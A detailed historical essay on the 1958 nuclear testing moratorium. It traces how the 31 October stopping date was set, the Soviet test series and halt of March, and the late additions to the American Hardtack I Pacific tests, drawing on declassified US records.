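# The rush of American and Soviet nuclear tests before the halt of November 1958

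## Nuclear testing in 1958 and how 31 October became the stopping date

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty. The halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. On 22 August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, which opened ten weeks later, on 31 October. During those ten weeks the American and Soviet programmes carried out several dozen test explosions, known as shots. Planners had scheduled some of them long before, but they added or brought forward others because a stop was coming, and these made up the rush. How far the ten weeks' notice caused the rush still matters because people who propose a pause in AI development also have to decide how much warning to give.

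### What a test was for

A nuclear weapon explodes in about a millionth of a second, at temperatures and pressures that no laboratory of the 1950s could reproduce and that the computers of the day could model only roughly. Designers therefore had to fire a new weapon to find out whether it worked. They most wanted to know its yield, the energy that the explosion releases, which they stated in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons of TNT). Rainier, an American underground shot of 1957, gave 1.7 kilotons, while Bravo, an American shot in the Pacific in 1954, gave fifteen megatons, more than twice what its designers had predicted. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) equates Bravo's yield with a thousand Hiroshima bombs. When a shot fell far short of its predicted yield, designers called it a fizzle.

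Some shots had narrower purposes. In a nuclear weapon, ordinary high explosive surrounds the nuclear material, and a plane crash or fire might set that explosive off. In a safety test, engineers set it off as an accident might, to check that there would be almost no nuclear yield. An effects test studied what a nuclear explosion does to ships, missiles, radio or radar, and did not aim to improve the weapon.

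In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, designed, made and tested nuclear weapons. Its two design laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, competed with each other, and the Defense Department told them what the armed forces wanted. The Soviet programme also had two design centres, in the closed cities of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. It tested on the Kazakh steppe near Semipalatinsk and fired its large shots on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

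American designers still had plenty to test in the summer of 1958. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a meeting in early August, John McCone, the AEC's chairman, listed warheads for missiles that would shoot down aircraft or other missiles, a warhead for the Polaris submarine missile that had so far reached only part of the desired yield, and "clean" bombs (those with little fallout) small enough for use in the field. General Alfred Starbird, also of the AEC, described the work as a pipeline. The laboratories spent two years preparing each Pacific series while a second two-year cycle ran for Nevada, so the work was almost continuous. Stopping at any time would therefore leave some designs unfinished, and the people working on them might leave. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles preferred a 24-month suspension to a 36-month one because it would be easier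 to keep staff in the laboratories, and McCone wanted an even shorter one.

A staff paper that Acting Secretary of State Herter sent to James Killian, the White House science adviser, recommended a suspension partly because it would freeze both countries' weapons at their existing level while the United States was ahead (*Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant*). Eisenhower's scientific advisers had reached that view in April. According to a government account in the Marshall Islands archive kept by ICAAD, a human-rights group, they wanted a lasting stop as soon as possible after Hardtack, the large Pacific series planned for that summer. In a paper that the State Department later published, an official working group judged any earlier stop undesirable and impractical.

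### Fallout and the experts at Geneva

Bravo had made testing a public issue. Its fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them. Burr and Montford count 231 American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. The AEC publicly denied that these did any harm, though its own studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout, getting into food. Eisenhower saw the damage to the country's reputation early, telling his National Security Council in May 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." The pressure to stop testing grew when the Soviet Union, having just finished a test series, announced a unilateral halt on 31 March 1958. It grew again on 10 August, when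 a United Nations scientific committee reported that even the smallest doses of radiation could do genetic harm.

American officials had long objected that nobody could police a test ban. That spring Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put the question to scientists. The conference of experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a single Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The experts reviewed the signs of a nuclear explosion (airborne debris, sound waves, ground tremors and radio pulses) and worked out how many monitoring posts it would take to detect one.

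They settled on about 170 posts, which they concluded would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They had also discussed a system of 650 posts that would detect underground explosions down to one kiloton. The report was vague about who would staff the posts and who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. Its underground figures were also less certain than they looked. Jacobson and Stein (1966) point out in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that the figures were extrapolated from one case, and McCone had made the same complaint about Rainier at the August meeting.

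Politically, however, the report removed the main Western reason for refusing a ban, because Soviet and Western scientists had agreed that inspectors could police one. Donald Quarles of the Defense Department thought that by going to Geneva at all, the United States had implicitly committed itself to suspending tests if the experts could agree on inspection.

### The offer of 22 August

The administration was divided until the end. The AEC wanted to keep testing, either underground or within a yearly limit on fallout, and the Defense Department wanted to exempt shots too small to detect. Dulles argued that the greater danger was that the country would be "isolated, encircled and strangled", and Eisenhower decided in favor of a halt.

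Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, said that the United States would withhold further tests "for a period of one year from the beginning of the negotiations" on two conditions. The other countries that had tested nuclear weapons had to agree in principle to negotiate a suspension together with an international control system, and the Soviet Union must not resume testing.

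After the first year, the suspension could continue one year at a time under the agreement to be negotiated, provided it was reciprocal. At the start of each year, the United States would have to be satisfied that the inspection system was in place and working, and that there was satisfactory progress towards "major and substantial arms control measures". The agreement would also have to deal with nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation.

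In his statement, Eisenhower gave 31 October only as the date by which American negotiators would be ready. Time magazine reported a one-year suspension "effective Oct. 31", and the suspension did begin then, but under Eisenhower's wording the year started when the talks opened, so a delay in the talks would have delayed the halt. The offer did not restrict American testing in the meantime, and Eisenhower did not say whether a Soviet test before the talks opened would cancel the offer.

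### How 1 October became 31 October

The draft of 19 August, three days before the announcement, called for a suspension of "up to one year beginning October 1, 1958", as Dulles quoted it in *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*. Officials had also considered a nine-month suspension. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Herter warned Eisenhower that nine months would look like a pause until the next test series was ready in the middle of 1959.

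The month's delay came from Britain. On 20 August Macmillan raised several objections in *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower*. He feared that the Russians would get their test ban without accepting inspection in return, and he worried about the French, who had yet to test a weapon. He would have preferred to stop only tests above 25 kilotons and to say nothing until the United Nations General Assembly met in September. At the end he added that Britain's newly announced test series would not finish before the middle of October.

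Dulles would not wait for the General Assembly, because by then the United States would seem to be giving in to Soviet pressure, but he gave way on the date. He wrote in *Telegram Dulte 2 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* that, "in view of your preoccupations", the Americans were willing to name 31 October. Macmillan thanked him for "accommodating us on the date" and promised a parallel British announcement in his answer of 21 August, which reached Washington in *Telegram Dulte 4 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* (Dulles, 1958). Neither man gave the reason outright, but it was very probably the British test series, because nothing else in Macmillan's message called for a later start to the suspension.

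Postponing the halt as a courtesy to Britain lengthened the notice period from forty days to seventy. Most of that autumn's American tests in Nevada, and nearly all of the Soviet tests in the Arctic, took place in the extra thirty days. Britain fired its last shot on 23 September, so it would have met the original date.

### What Moscow accepted

The Soviet government replied on 30 August in a brief note, which *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Arkadev, 1958) circulated at the United Nations. Moscow was prepared to begin negotiations on 31 October, preferably in Geneva, to reach an agreement on "the permanent discontinuance" of tests, and it proposed to limit the talks to two or three weeks. It did not mention a one-year suspension in the note.

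Khrushchev addressed that in answers to a *Pravda* correspondent, which were released with the note. He said a one-year suspension was "completely meaningless" because preparing the next series of tests took exactly a year. (Herter had feared the same objection to nine months.) Khrushchev called the demand for a working control system artificial, now that the experts had shown control to be feasible, and he treated the demand for progress on disarmament as a way of wrecking the whole effort. He also counted more than thirty American explosions between 28 April and 26 July, and noted that Britain had begun a new series on the same day it said it was ready to talk. He said such acts released the Soviet Union from the obligation it had taken on in March. The Wilson Center's *Fourth Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong* (1958) shows that he had told Mao the same on 3 August, almost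 three weeks before Eisenhower spoke.

The Soviet Union agreed to start talks on 31 October, but not to stop testing then. American summaries often conflate the two. Burr and Montford, for instance, write that the three powers would negotiate over whether to make "the moratorium permanent", as if all three had already accepted one. But on the day Khrushchev's reply appeared, Cumming, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, pointed out in *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles* that Khrushchev had not said whether Moscow would join the one-year suspension. Soviet commentators had earlier complained that 31 October was too late, so Cumming took Khrushchev's sudden acceptance of the date as a sign that he meant to test before then, and he was right. Moscow restated its position in late October. Jacobson and Stein record that once the talks had begun, the Soviet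 delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, repeatedly told the conference that his government would agree only to a permanent end to testing.

The stopping date was thus a date for the American and British programmes alone.

| 1958 | Tests and related events |
|---|---|
| January to 22 March | Soviet tests in Kazakhstan and at Novaya Zemlya |
| 31 March | The Soviet Union announces its unilateral halt |
| 28 April | Grapple Y, a single British shot at Christmas Island in the Pacific |
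| 28 April to 18 August | Hardtack I, the American series in the Pacific |
| 1 July to 21 August | Conference of experts in Geneva |
| 22 August | Eisenhower's announcement, with a parallel British one |
| 22 August to 23 September | Grapple Z, the British series at Christmas Island |
| 27 August to 6 September | Argus, American shots high above the South Atlantic |
| 30 August | The Soviet note agreeing to negotiate |
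| 12 September to 30 October | Hardtack II, the American series in Nevada |
| 30 September to 25 October | Soviet autumn series at Novaya Zemlya |
| 31 October | Talks open in Geneva; the American and British suspension begins |
| 1 and 3 November | The last two Soviet shots |

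## The Soviet tests of early 1958 and the halt of 31 March

The Soviet Union had already carried out an intensive series of tests in 1958 and then halted testing on 31 March, almost five months before Eisenhower made his offer. Soviet designers could have fired their most urgent shots before the halt if they knew the date in advance, but American and British designers learned of the halt only when Moscow announced it.

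### Thirteen shots in eleven weeks

A catalogue of Soviet tests released by the Russian government in 1996 lists thirteen shots between 4 January and 22 March 1958, all in the air. *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a working paper by the American environmental group NRDC, reproduces the catalogue.

| Date (1958) | Site | Yield (kilotons) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Semipalatinsk | 1.3 | Weapon development |
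| 17 January | Semipalatinsk | 0.5 | Weapon development |
| 23 February | Novaya Zemlya | 860 | Weapon development |
| 27 February | Novaya Zemlya | 250 | Weapon development |
| 27 February | Novaya Zemlya | 1,500 | Weapon development |
| 13 March | Semipalatinsk | 1.2 | Weapon development |
| 14 March | Semipalatinsk | 35 | Weapon development |
| 14 March | Novaya Zemlya | 40 | Physics study |
| 15 March | Semipalatinsk | 14 | Weapon development |
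| 18 March | Semipalatinsk | 0.16 | Physics study |
| 20 March | Semipalatinsk | 12 | Weapon development |
| 21 March | Novaya Zemlya | 650 | Weapon development |
| 22 March | Semipalatinsk | 18 | Weapon development |

The five shots at Novaya Zemlya released a total of 3.3 megatons, while the eight near Semipalatinsk released only 82 kilotons. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005) report in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* that officials chose the Arctic islands for the largest explosions in 1957 because a 1.6-megaton shot near Semipalatinsk in November 1955 had spread fallout over eastern Kazakhstan and western Siberia. Heavy bombers flew most of the bombs to the islands from an airbase on the Kola Peninsula, about 1,000 kilometres away. A state commission in Moscow decided which device to test next, and its head, who was usually at the islands, chose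 the time according to the weather. NRDC suggests that many Soviet tests below 20 kilotons were trials of the fission first stage that sets off the rest of a hydrogen bomb.

Eleven of the thirteen shots came in the last four weeks, eight of them in the ten days from 13 to 22 March. The Soviet Union had fired sixteen in all of 1957. The season was also unusual. March is the coldest month at Novaya Zemlya, averaging about 20 degrees below zero, and in the other years of atmospheric testing there (1957, 1961 and 1962), every atmospheric shot took place between August and December.

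A rush to finish before an announcement would explain both the pace and the season of the tests, but the polar winter might explain them too. The islands had opened to hydrogen-bomb drops only in September 1957, and the polar night begins there in mid-November and lasts for months, so late February may have been the first good chance to resume. Determining which explanation is right would take a Soviet record of when the leadership chose 31 March and when it told the designers.

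The total of thirteen depends on which tests are counted. The Russian catalogue leaves out most experiments that released about a ton of energy or less, and some later lists add two of these near Semipalatinsk, on 13 and 15 March, to make fifteen. *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985*, a Western list by Sands, Norris and Cochran, has no entry between 15 and 20 March, so it misses the 160-ton shot of 18 March. These differences do not affect the large shots.

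Small shots escaped notice because American instruments detected them less reliably. An Air Force report enclosed with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958) describes ten stations around the Soviet Union that recorded the pressure waves from explosions. Each had four microphones at the corners of a square six to ten miles wide, and the order in which a wave reached them showed the direction it came from. With these stations and its other instruments, the Air Force expected to identify 90 to 100 percent of explosions of ten kilotons or more, but only 30 percent at three kilotons.

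Nine of the thirteen shots were above ten kilotons. American intelligence was late to discover at least one of the other four. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1958) for 29 March reported a "hitherto undiscovered" test at Semipalatinsk on 13 March. The American government therefore probably had a good picture of the series by the time Moscow announced that it was over.

### The announcement and Eisenhower's answer

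On 31 March, nine days after the last shot, the Soviet legislature, the Supreme Soviet, resolved to stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviet Union would be free to resume if those countries kept testing. Khrushchev, who had become premier a few days earlier, repeated the declaration in a letter to Eisenhower on 4 April.

The reservation was almost certain to apply, because the United States had long since announced its next Pacific series, which was due to begin in four weeks. Washington could either cancel tests that its laboratories had spent two years preparing, or carry them out and release Moscow from its promise.

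Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, replied on 8 April that the declaration seemed "peculiar". The Soviet Union had just finished a series of "unprecedented intensity", he wrote, and was now announcing "in bold headlines" that it would not test again, while adding "in small type" that it might. He also complained of secrecy. At Bermuda in March 1957 the Americans and British had promised to announce their test series well in advance, and had offered to register the tests with the United Nations and admit some international observers if the Soviet Union did the same. Moscow had never responded.

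Eisenhower's phrase fits the number of shots but not their size. The thirteen shots released about 3.4 megatons in all, whereas two shots at Novaya Zemlya the previous autumn had released 4.5 megatons within two weeks. The Soviet Union answered, correctly, that the West had tested more overall. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. About eighty of these were Soviet, going by the Russian catalogue, so the Americans and British together fired nearly twice as many. But Eisenhower was objecting to what had happened in the past few weeks, which the Soviet reply did not really address.

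Most of Eisenhower's letter argued that testing was secondary. He wanted an inspected end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, with existing stocks going to peaceful uses, after which it would be "natural" to suspend tests. But he also took up Khrushchev's phrase about the "necessary international control" and proposed that technicians from both sides begin at once to work out what control was necessary. That proposal led to the conference of experts in Geneva, which in turn led to the August offer.

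### What American intelligence thought a stop would cost

The US government had been studying a test ban since January. A panel of the National Security Council, chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe, examined what each country would lose by stopping its tests. For the Soviet side, the panel drew on a CIA study of 18 March 1958, *Impact of a September 1958 Nuclear Test Moratorium on Soviet Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. The State Department's edition of the panel's papers withholds all sixteen pages of that study, but the panel's report and later citations reveal some of its contents.

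As the title suggests, the CIA was considering a stop in September, after the American Pacific series. The Department of Defense's *The Effects of a Total Suspension or Cessation of Nuclear Testing* (1958), a memorandum of 21 March, also assumed a total suspension from 1 September. These officials were estimating the effects of a joint stop, but the Soviet Union stopped alone in the spring.

Sands and colleagues cite a CIA count of eleven Soviet hydrogen-bomb tests by the end of February 1958, three of them in the last week of that month, which agrees with the Russian catalogue. They also say the agency saw signs that Soviet designers had been getting more yield from a given weight of bomb since August 1957. If so, the halt interrupted their progress.

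Bethe's panel expected Soviet warheads to meet most of the country's major military needs by the end of 1958, assuming more tests. The panel had measured Soviet yields from tests before 1 January and extended the trend through the year. Unless the Soviet Union ran the necessary tests in 1958, the panel would not credit it with the lighter warheads, such as a powerful one weighing 1,000 pounds, or with a 20-megaton bomb. The panel's figures left out the shots of January to March, which may have filled some of these gaps.

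The panel thought a ban enforced by inspectors would make it extremely difficult for Soviet designers to develop more powerful boosted warheads, in which a little fusion fuel raises the yield of a fission bomb. It expected the ban to badly hamper their work on megaton weapons as well.

The Soviet Union had less need of such refinements. Light designs mattered more to the Americans because Soviet long-range missiles could lift heavier warheads and Soviet shorter-range missiles had less distance to cover. The panel also expected leaks and espionage to bring Soviet weapons closer to American ones even without tests. But it judged that the Soviet Union, being behind, would improve faster if testing went on, and that indefinite testing would leave both countries with comparable weapons. By that reasoning a joint stop favoured the United States, but the panel's members could not agree on whether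 it would be a net military advantage.

The panel discussed how a suspension might affect American weapons laboratories. If the staff thought it temporary, they would keep working and build up a backlog of untested designs to fire when testing resumed, but if they thought it permanent, the weapons groups would quickly decline. The Soviet laboratories had the same reason to keep working, because their government had publicly stated the terms on which it would test again.

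In an estimate of December 1957, which the National Security Council panel cited, American intelligence analysts also considered how Moscow might get out of a moratorium. They thought that if the Soviet leaders had an overriding need to test and ran a fairly high risk of being caught, Moscow would probably denounce the moratorium openly and limit the political damage with false accusations against the West. After the reservation of 31 March, Moscow didn't need false accusations, because once the Pacific series began it could truthfully say that the West was still testing.

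### How much Moscow gave up

Eisenhower implied in his letter that the announcement was propaganda timed to follow a finished test series. The dates support him, as do earlier gaps in Soviet testing. The Russian catalogue lists no tests between 25 March and 24 August 1956, or between 16 April and 22 August 1957. In 1958 the gap lasted from 22 March to 30 September, only forty days longer than in 1956. Most of the unilateral halt therefore fell in months when the Soviet Union had not tested in the previous two years either.

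Other evidence also suggests that the offer was sincere. The condition for resuming was met on 28 April, when the United States and Britain both tested weapons, but the Soviet Union waited another five months. It still had weapons to test. Designers had tested the warhead for the R-12, a medium-range missile, on 23 February and 21 March, and they returned to it in the autumn. If the Americans had accepted the offer, the Soviet Union would also have committed itself to stopping while it was behind.

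The five-month wait is weaker evidence than it looks. Khrushchev said in August that a new series took a year to prepare, and if that was even roughly true, Soviet crews may not have been ready to test much sooner.

Soviet leaders could mean the offer and still time it to their advantage, and the timing at least looks calculated. They could expect Washington to refuse, in which case they would lose a few weeks of testing at most and gain credit with a public alarmed by fallout. Acceptance would have set their designers back further, but it would also have cancelled the American series.

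The American laboratories had no chance to fit in extra shots before 31 March. Afterwards, they had good reason to treat the Pacific series as their last for some time, because the Soviet Union had publicly stopped testing and Eisenhower's advisers recommended in April that the United States stop too once that series was over.

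## Hardtack I, the American Pacific tests of April to August 1958

The laboratories now had reason to treat Operation Hardtack as their last Pacific series. It was later called Hardtack I to distinguish it from the Nevada tests of that autumn. Between 28 April and 18 August 1958 its crews fired 35 shots, as many as the United States had fired in the Pacific in all the years before, according to Gladeck, Gould and colleagues (1982), in *Operation Hardtack I*. The series had grown from 25 firm shots in January, partly because officials expected a halt to testing that nobody had yet agreed to. Eisenhower's announcement of 22 August came four days after the last shot, so accounts that attribute the series' size to the announcement are wrong.

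### The plan before the first shot

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until the end of June 1958, sent Eisenhower a first estimate of 25 shots on 2 August 1957. According to the AEC's *Draft Letter to the President*, Eisenhower approved the series a week later but told Strauss to hold the number of shots to the minimum that essential defense objectives required. AEC papers show that he also wanted the whole test period to be as short as possible.

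The Defense Department accepted the instruction with a reservation. General Herbert Loper, who handled the department's dealings with the Atomic Energy Commission, explained it at a commission meeting early that autumn, about six months before the Soviet halt. He said that in setting its minimum, the department had to consider that Hardtack "might be the last opportunity for large-scale testing". At the same meeting, General Starbird said that the laboratories wanted to test many weapons, but he doubted that they could get approval and money for all of them. Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, wanted to limit fallout outside the test area to about six megatons of fission, which produces most of an explosion's radioactive debris.

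Loper's warning had no visible effect on the numbers, which at first went down.

| Date | Size of the plan |
|---|---|
| 2 August 1957 | About 25 shots |
| 6 November 1957 | 22 firm shots, 3 contingent, possibly 1 demonstration |
| 17 January 1958 | 24 firm shots, 3 contingent |
| 29 January 1958 | 25 firm shots, 2 contingent, 1 demonstration |
| 18 August 1958 | 35 shots fired |

The laboratories would fire a contingent shot only if the results of other shots called for it. The demonstration was to show United Nations observers a "clean" weapon. Even in November Strauss thought the plan too big. Minutes in the ICAAD archive record his proposal to drop one of the two large high-altitude shots, which would have cut both the number of tests and the fallout. According to the letter that Eisenhower approved on 3 December, also in the archive, the series would produce slightly more worldwide fallout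 than the 1956 Pacific series and less than half as much as the 1954 series.

The number then climbed back to 25 because of ordinary military demand, and nobody justified the additions by the prospect of a ban. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)'s *Operation Hardtack Test Program* (1958) gives two reasons for the rise from 22 firm shots to 24. On 12 December the Defense Department told the AEC that it was speeding up the Polaris missile and wanted the warhead sooner, so the laboratories had to rearrange and enlarge that part of the programme. They had also hoped to design a warhead for Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile, using data from a similar device, but decided that they would have to test it separately. Starbird asked for one more shot on 22 January. According to *Notes from USAEC Meetings (Minutes)*, Strauss complained that this would undo the cuts the President had asked for,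 and he blamed the Defense Department for wanting more and more types of weapon. The commission still approved the revised programme (ICAAD), as did Eisenhower on 31 January.

### The additions of June

By the end of March Strauss believed that Hardtack would be the last series in the Pacific. Officials had also been studying a suspension in September, which served as an informal deadline. On 21 May Starbird told the commissioners that the department was anxious to fire two air-defence missiles with nuclear warheads from an air base in Florida by 1 September, because a moratorium might come that year. He thought the tests desirable but feared that the country "may be accelerating too many weapons tests" to meet the date.

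The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in a quarterly report, *Part III Weapons* (1958), that the yields of several Pacific shots had fallen well short of expectations. Koa, for example, yielded about 1.4 megatons instead of the 1.75 its designers expected.

On 28 May Starbird proposed two additional shots and one more contingent shot. Commissioner John Floberg doubted Eisenhower would agree, given the President's concern about fallout and the number of shots. Another commissioner, Harold Vance, replied that the President would probably not object in the present international climate, since Hardtack might be the last series. The minutes, which ICAAD also holds, put the fission total with the new shots at 8.4 megatons, well above the six Libby had wanted in the autumn.

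Strauss changed his position at the meeting of 12 June. He had pressed for fewer shots since the previous autumn, but he now thought a moratorium quite likely to follow Hardtack, and said the laboratories should therefore carry out any test they considered important, "without regard to the total number of shots". Floberg agreed, and suggested telling the President that this was the main reason for the request. Libby asked the secretary not to record him as approving. He said the laboratories had not finished analysing data from earlier series, and that this might be why some of the new designs had disappointed.

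Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, shared Libby's view that the laboratories tested too much. In January he had written to Starbird that his laboratory was turning into a factory for weapon designs. If a moratorium gave its staff time to sit down and think, he wrote, "we might think of something". The letter appears in *LASL Monthly Program Reports*, a set of notes from the laboratories' files.

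Strauss did not follow Floberg's suggestion. In his 12 June letter to Eisenhower, also in the ICAAD archive, he justified the extra shots by citing the disappointing results, recent laboratory research and a special Defense Department request for early development of certain weapons. He does not give a possible ban as a reason in the declassified text. Starbird had shown the same caution in April, when he said that the AEC should not appear to be hurrying its underground tests in anticipation of a disarmament agreement.

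Eisenhower approved the request on 13 June, by which time the crews had fired fifteen shots. He had earlier asked for as few tests as possible. But he evidently understood the situation without being told, because he also said he hoped the small underground series planned for Nevada that autumn could start early, before the Pacific series ended.

### How many shots the expected ban added

Censors have removed the list of new shots from Strauss's letter, but the shot totals give a minimum number. The January plan provided for at most 28 shots, including the contingent shots and the demonstration. Two of these, the contingent shot Buckeye and the demonstration shot Pinon, never took place. That leaves at most 26 planned shots among the 35 fired, so at least nine were new. The firing schedule in Joint Task Force Seven's *Report of the Commander, Task Group 7.1* (1958) fits that figure. It marks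 about ten shots as either late additions or devices sent home for modification. Two of them, Aspen and Poplar, were delayed 11 and 32 days for technical changes, which suggests that they were the modified ones and the other eight or so were additions.

On 28 May, Starbird had asked for only three extra shots. Either the request grew considerably in two weeks or officials approved more shots later. Eisenhower approved 25 firm shots in January for military reasons and the rest from June onwards. Meade (2022), in *Hardtack I*, a short history from Los Alamos, combines these two decisions when he writes that Eisenhower gave reluctant permission for 35 tests because of the likely moratorium.

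Fear of a ban cannot account for all nine or more additions either. Designers would have wanted to repeat a failed test in any year, and they had reason to do it at once because the ships, instruments and crews were already in place and planners did not expect another series at Enewetak until the spring of 1960. The Defense Department's special request may have come from the usual pressure for new weapons or from an attempt to get them before testing stopped. The declassified papers do not identify those weapons, and no document gives a motive for each shot.

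The minutes are better evidence of why the commission stopped resisting. In January Strauss had complained about adding a single test, and in June he told his colleagues to ignore the total. The technical arguments for more shots were much the same in both months, but by June he expected a ban. That expectation probably enlarged the series mainly because the people who had been limiting it stopped doing so.

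Even then, the AEC did not add every shot it could. Strauss told Eisenhower that the commission had considered moving some of the autumn Nevada shots to the Pacific but had decided against it to avoid prolonging the series. He wanted to reconsider only if the Nevada tests did not go ahead. On 14 August, eight days before the announcement, Starbird reported that he and the Defense Department had agreed not to fire a third high-altitude shot from Johnston Island.

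### What the shots were for and what they found

The series released about 35.6 megatons, according to NukeWorker's *Hardtack I*, roughly ten times the yield of the Soviet tests of that winter. The yields in Meade's list add up to the same total if Poplar's, misprinted as 9.3 kilotons, is corrected to 9.3 megatons. Four shots (Poplar, Oak, Teak and Orange) produced almost three quarters of the total, while thirteen of the 35 yielded less than 20 kilotons each.

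Of the 35 shots, 30 were for weapon development, split equally between Los Alamos and Livermore, and five tested weapon effects. Los Alamos fired its shots at Enewetak atoll (then spelled Eniwetok by Americans) in the Marshall Islands, and Livermore fired most of its shots at nearby Bikini. Livermore moved its last few to Enewetak, where the weather was slightly better, partly to finish the series sooner. Crews placed 26 of the devices on barges, which made preparation easier and limited contamination.

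The development shots covered warheads for Polaris and for long-range missiles, heavy hydrogen bombs, anti-aircraft warheads and small battlefield weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958) shows that the results were mixed. Based on the tests, the commission chose a device to develop into a new heavy bomb, in ordinary and "clean" versions. It cancelled one warhead for intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles because another of the same weight gave a slightly better yield. The one safety test succeeded, and production of the weapon tested continued.

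Quince, a surface shot on 6 August, was meant to have a very small yield but produced none. Twelve days later, Livermore fired Fig on the same islet. It yielded 20 tons, a thousandth of the yield of a typical 20-kiloton weapon. Fig was the last nuclear test in the Marshall Islands.

Libby told the commission in July that the series had brought a "remarkable breakthrough" in clean weapons, but foreign scientists did not get to see one. Six countries, including Sweden, Canada and France, had accepted invitations to watch Pinon, the planned demonstration shot, and the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had declined. On 10 July the commission agreed to recommend cancelling Pinon to recover three or four million of the ten million dollars it would cost. A week later, after the State Department, the CIA and the US Information Agency had objected, the commission changed its mind. Eisenhower cancelled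 the shot anyway, and the State Department announced the decision on 26 July. The commission told Congress that the timing conflicted with the Geneva conference. Meade adds that few countries were interested, and that Los Alamos and the Defense Department thought the debris would reveal secrets.

### Wahoo and Umbrella, the underwater shots

The five effects tests had been in the plan since November 1957, so neither the Soviet halt nor the June additions explains them. Two of the five were for the Navy, which wanted to know what its own atomic depth charges would do to nearby ships. Wahoo, a nine-kiloton shot on 16 May, exploded 500 feet down in the open ocean off Enewetak. Umbrella, an eight-kiloton shot on 9 June, exploded on the floor of the lagoon, 150 feet down. The Navy could then compare an explosion in deep water with one in shallow water, where the bottom reflects the shock.

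For both shots, crews moored target ships at various distances and fitted them with instruments to measure the pressure in the water and the air, the strain on hulls and machinery, and the radioactive spray that settled on the decks. The Navy also wanted to know how much contamination entered a ship through its ventilation system and boiler air intakes. It planned to use these measurements to work out how far away a ship or aircraft had to be when it used such a weapon, and how to build ships that could withstand the shock.

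These were only the third and fourth underwater shots the United States had fired to study their effects, after one at Bikini in 1946 and one off the West Coast in 1955. They greatly increased what the Navy knew about such explosions.

### Teak and Orange and where to fire them

The other three effects tests concerned missile defence. Yucca, the first shot of the series, was a 1.7-kiloton device that exploded beneath a balloon at an altitude of about 26 kilometres. Redstone missiles carried Teak and Orange, which yielded 3.8 megatons each. Military planners wanted to find out whether a nuclear explosion above most of the atmosphere could destroy an incoming warhead, and how it would affect radio and radar.

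Teak was originally scheduled for launch from the Marshall Islands on 16 April. Shortly before the launch date, new calculations showed that the flash could injure the eyes of anyone who looked at it from up to about 350 miles away. Between 2,000 and 4,000 islanders lived within that range. Starbird still recommended firing on schedule. According to minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (1958), he said that a much smaller explosion would not give the Defense Department the data it needed, and that even at 40 kilotons the flash would reach some of the islands. The commissioners discussed taking everyone off the islands by ship for a day.

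Strauss wanted to move the shots. He questioned why they were so urgent when the commission had known nothing of them six months before. At the Pentagon on 7 April he met Dulles, Killian, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Strauss (1958), in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, describes Donald Quarles arguing that a move to Johnston Island would take five to seven months and cost perhaps 20 million dollars. Killian generally supported Quarles. Strauss answered that the United States held the islands in trust for the United Nations and had a moral obligation to the people who lived there. He put the cost at five or six million dollars, which he considered trivial by comparison. Dulles made the more practical argument that an injury to any islander would endanger the whole series.

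The Defense Department gave way, and Eisenhower approved the move the same day. The next day Libby explained the decision to Congress. He wrote in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Special Shots for Hardtack* (1958) that even with American officials posted on every atoll, the commission could not be certain that nobody would look.

Johnston Island lies about 1,300 kilometres from Hawaii, and its launch site had yet to be built. A delay of five to seven months would have taken the shots past 1 September, when officials thought a suspension might begin. The actual delay was only about a hundred days. Teak exploded at an altitude of 76 kilometres on 31 July, and Orange at 42 kilometres on 11 August. Clouds prevented AEC observers from collecting some important data, though aircraft gathered samples of the debris. Starbird and the Defense Department still agreed that a third shot was unnecessary.

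### The missile-warhead test that Eisenhower's meeting ended

The announcement of 22 August led to one attempt to extend the Pacific tests. The next day the Defense Department sent the AEC a list of the tests it wanted before the suspension, including another high-yield shot at Enewetak to follow up the work on warheads for intercontinental missiles. The AEC had recently begun to study an improved warhead for the Atlas and Titan missiles, and the shot may have been for that.

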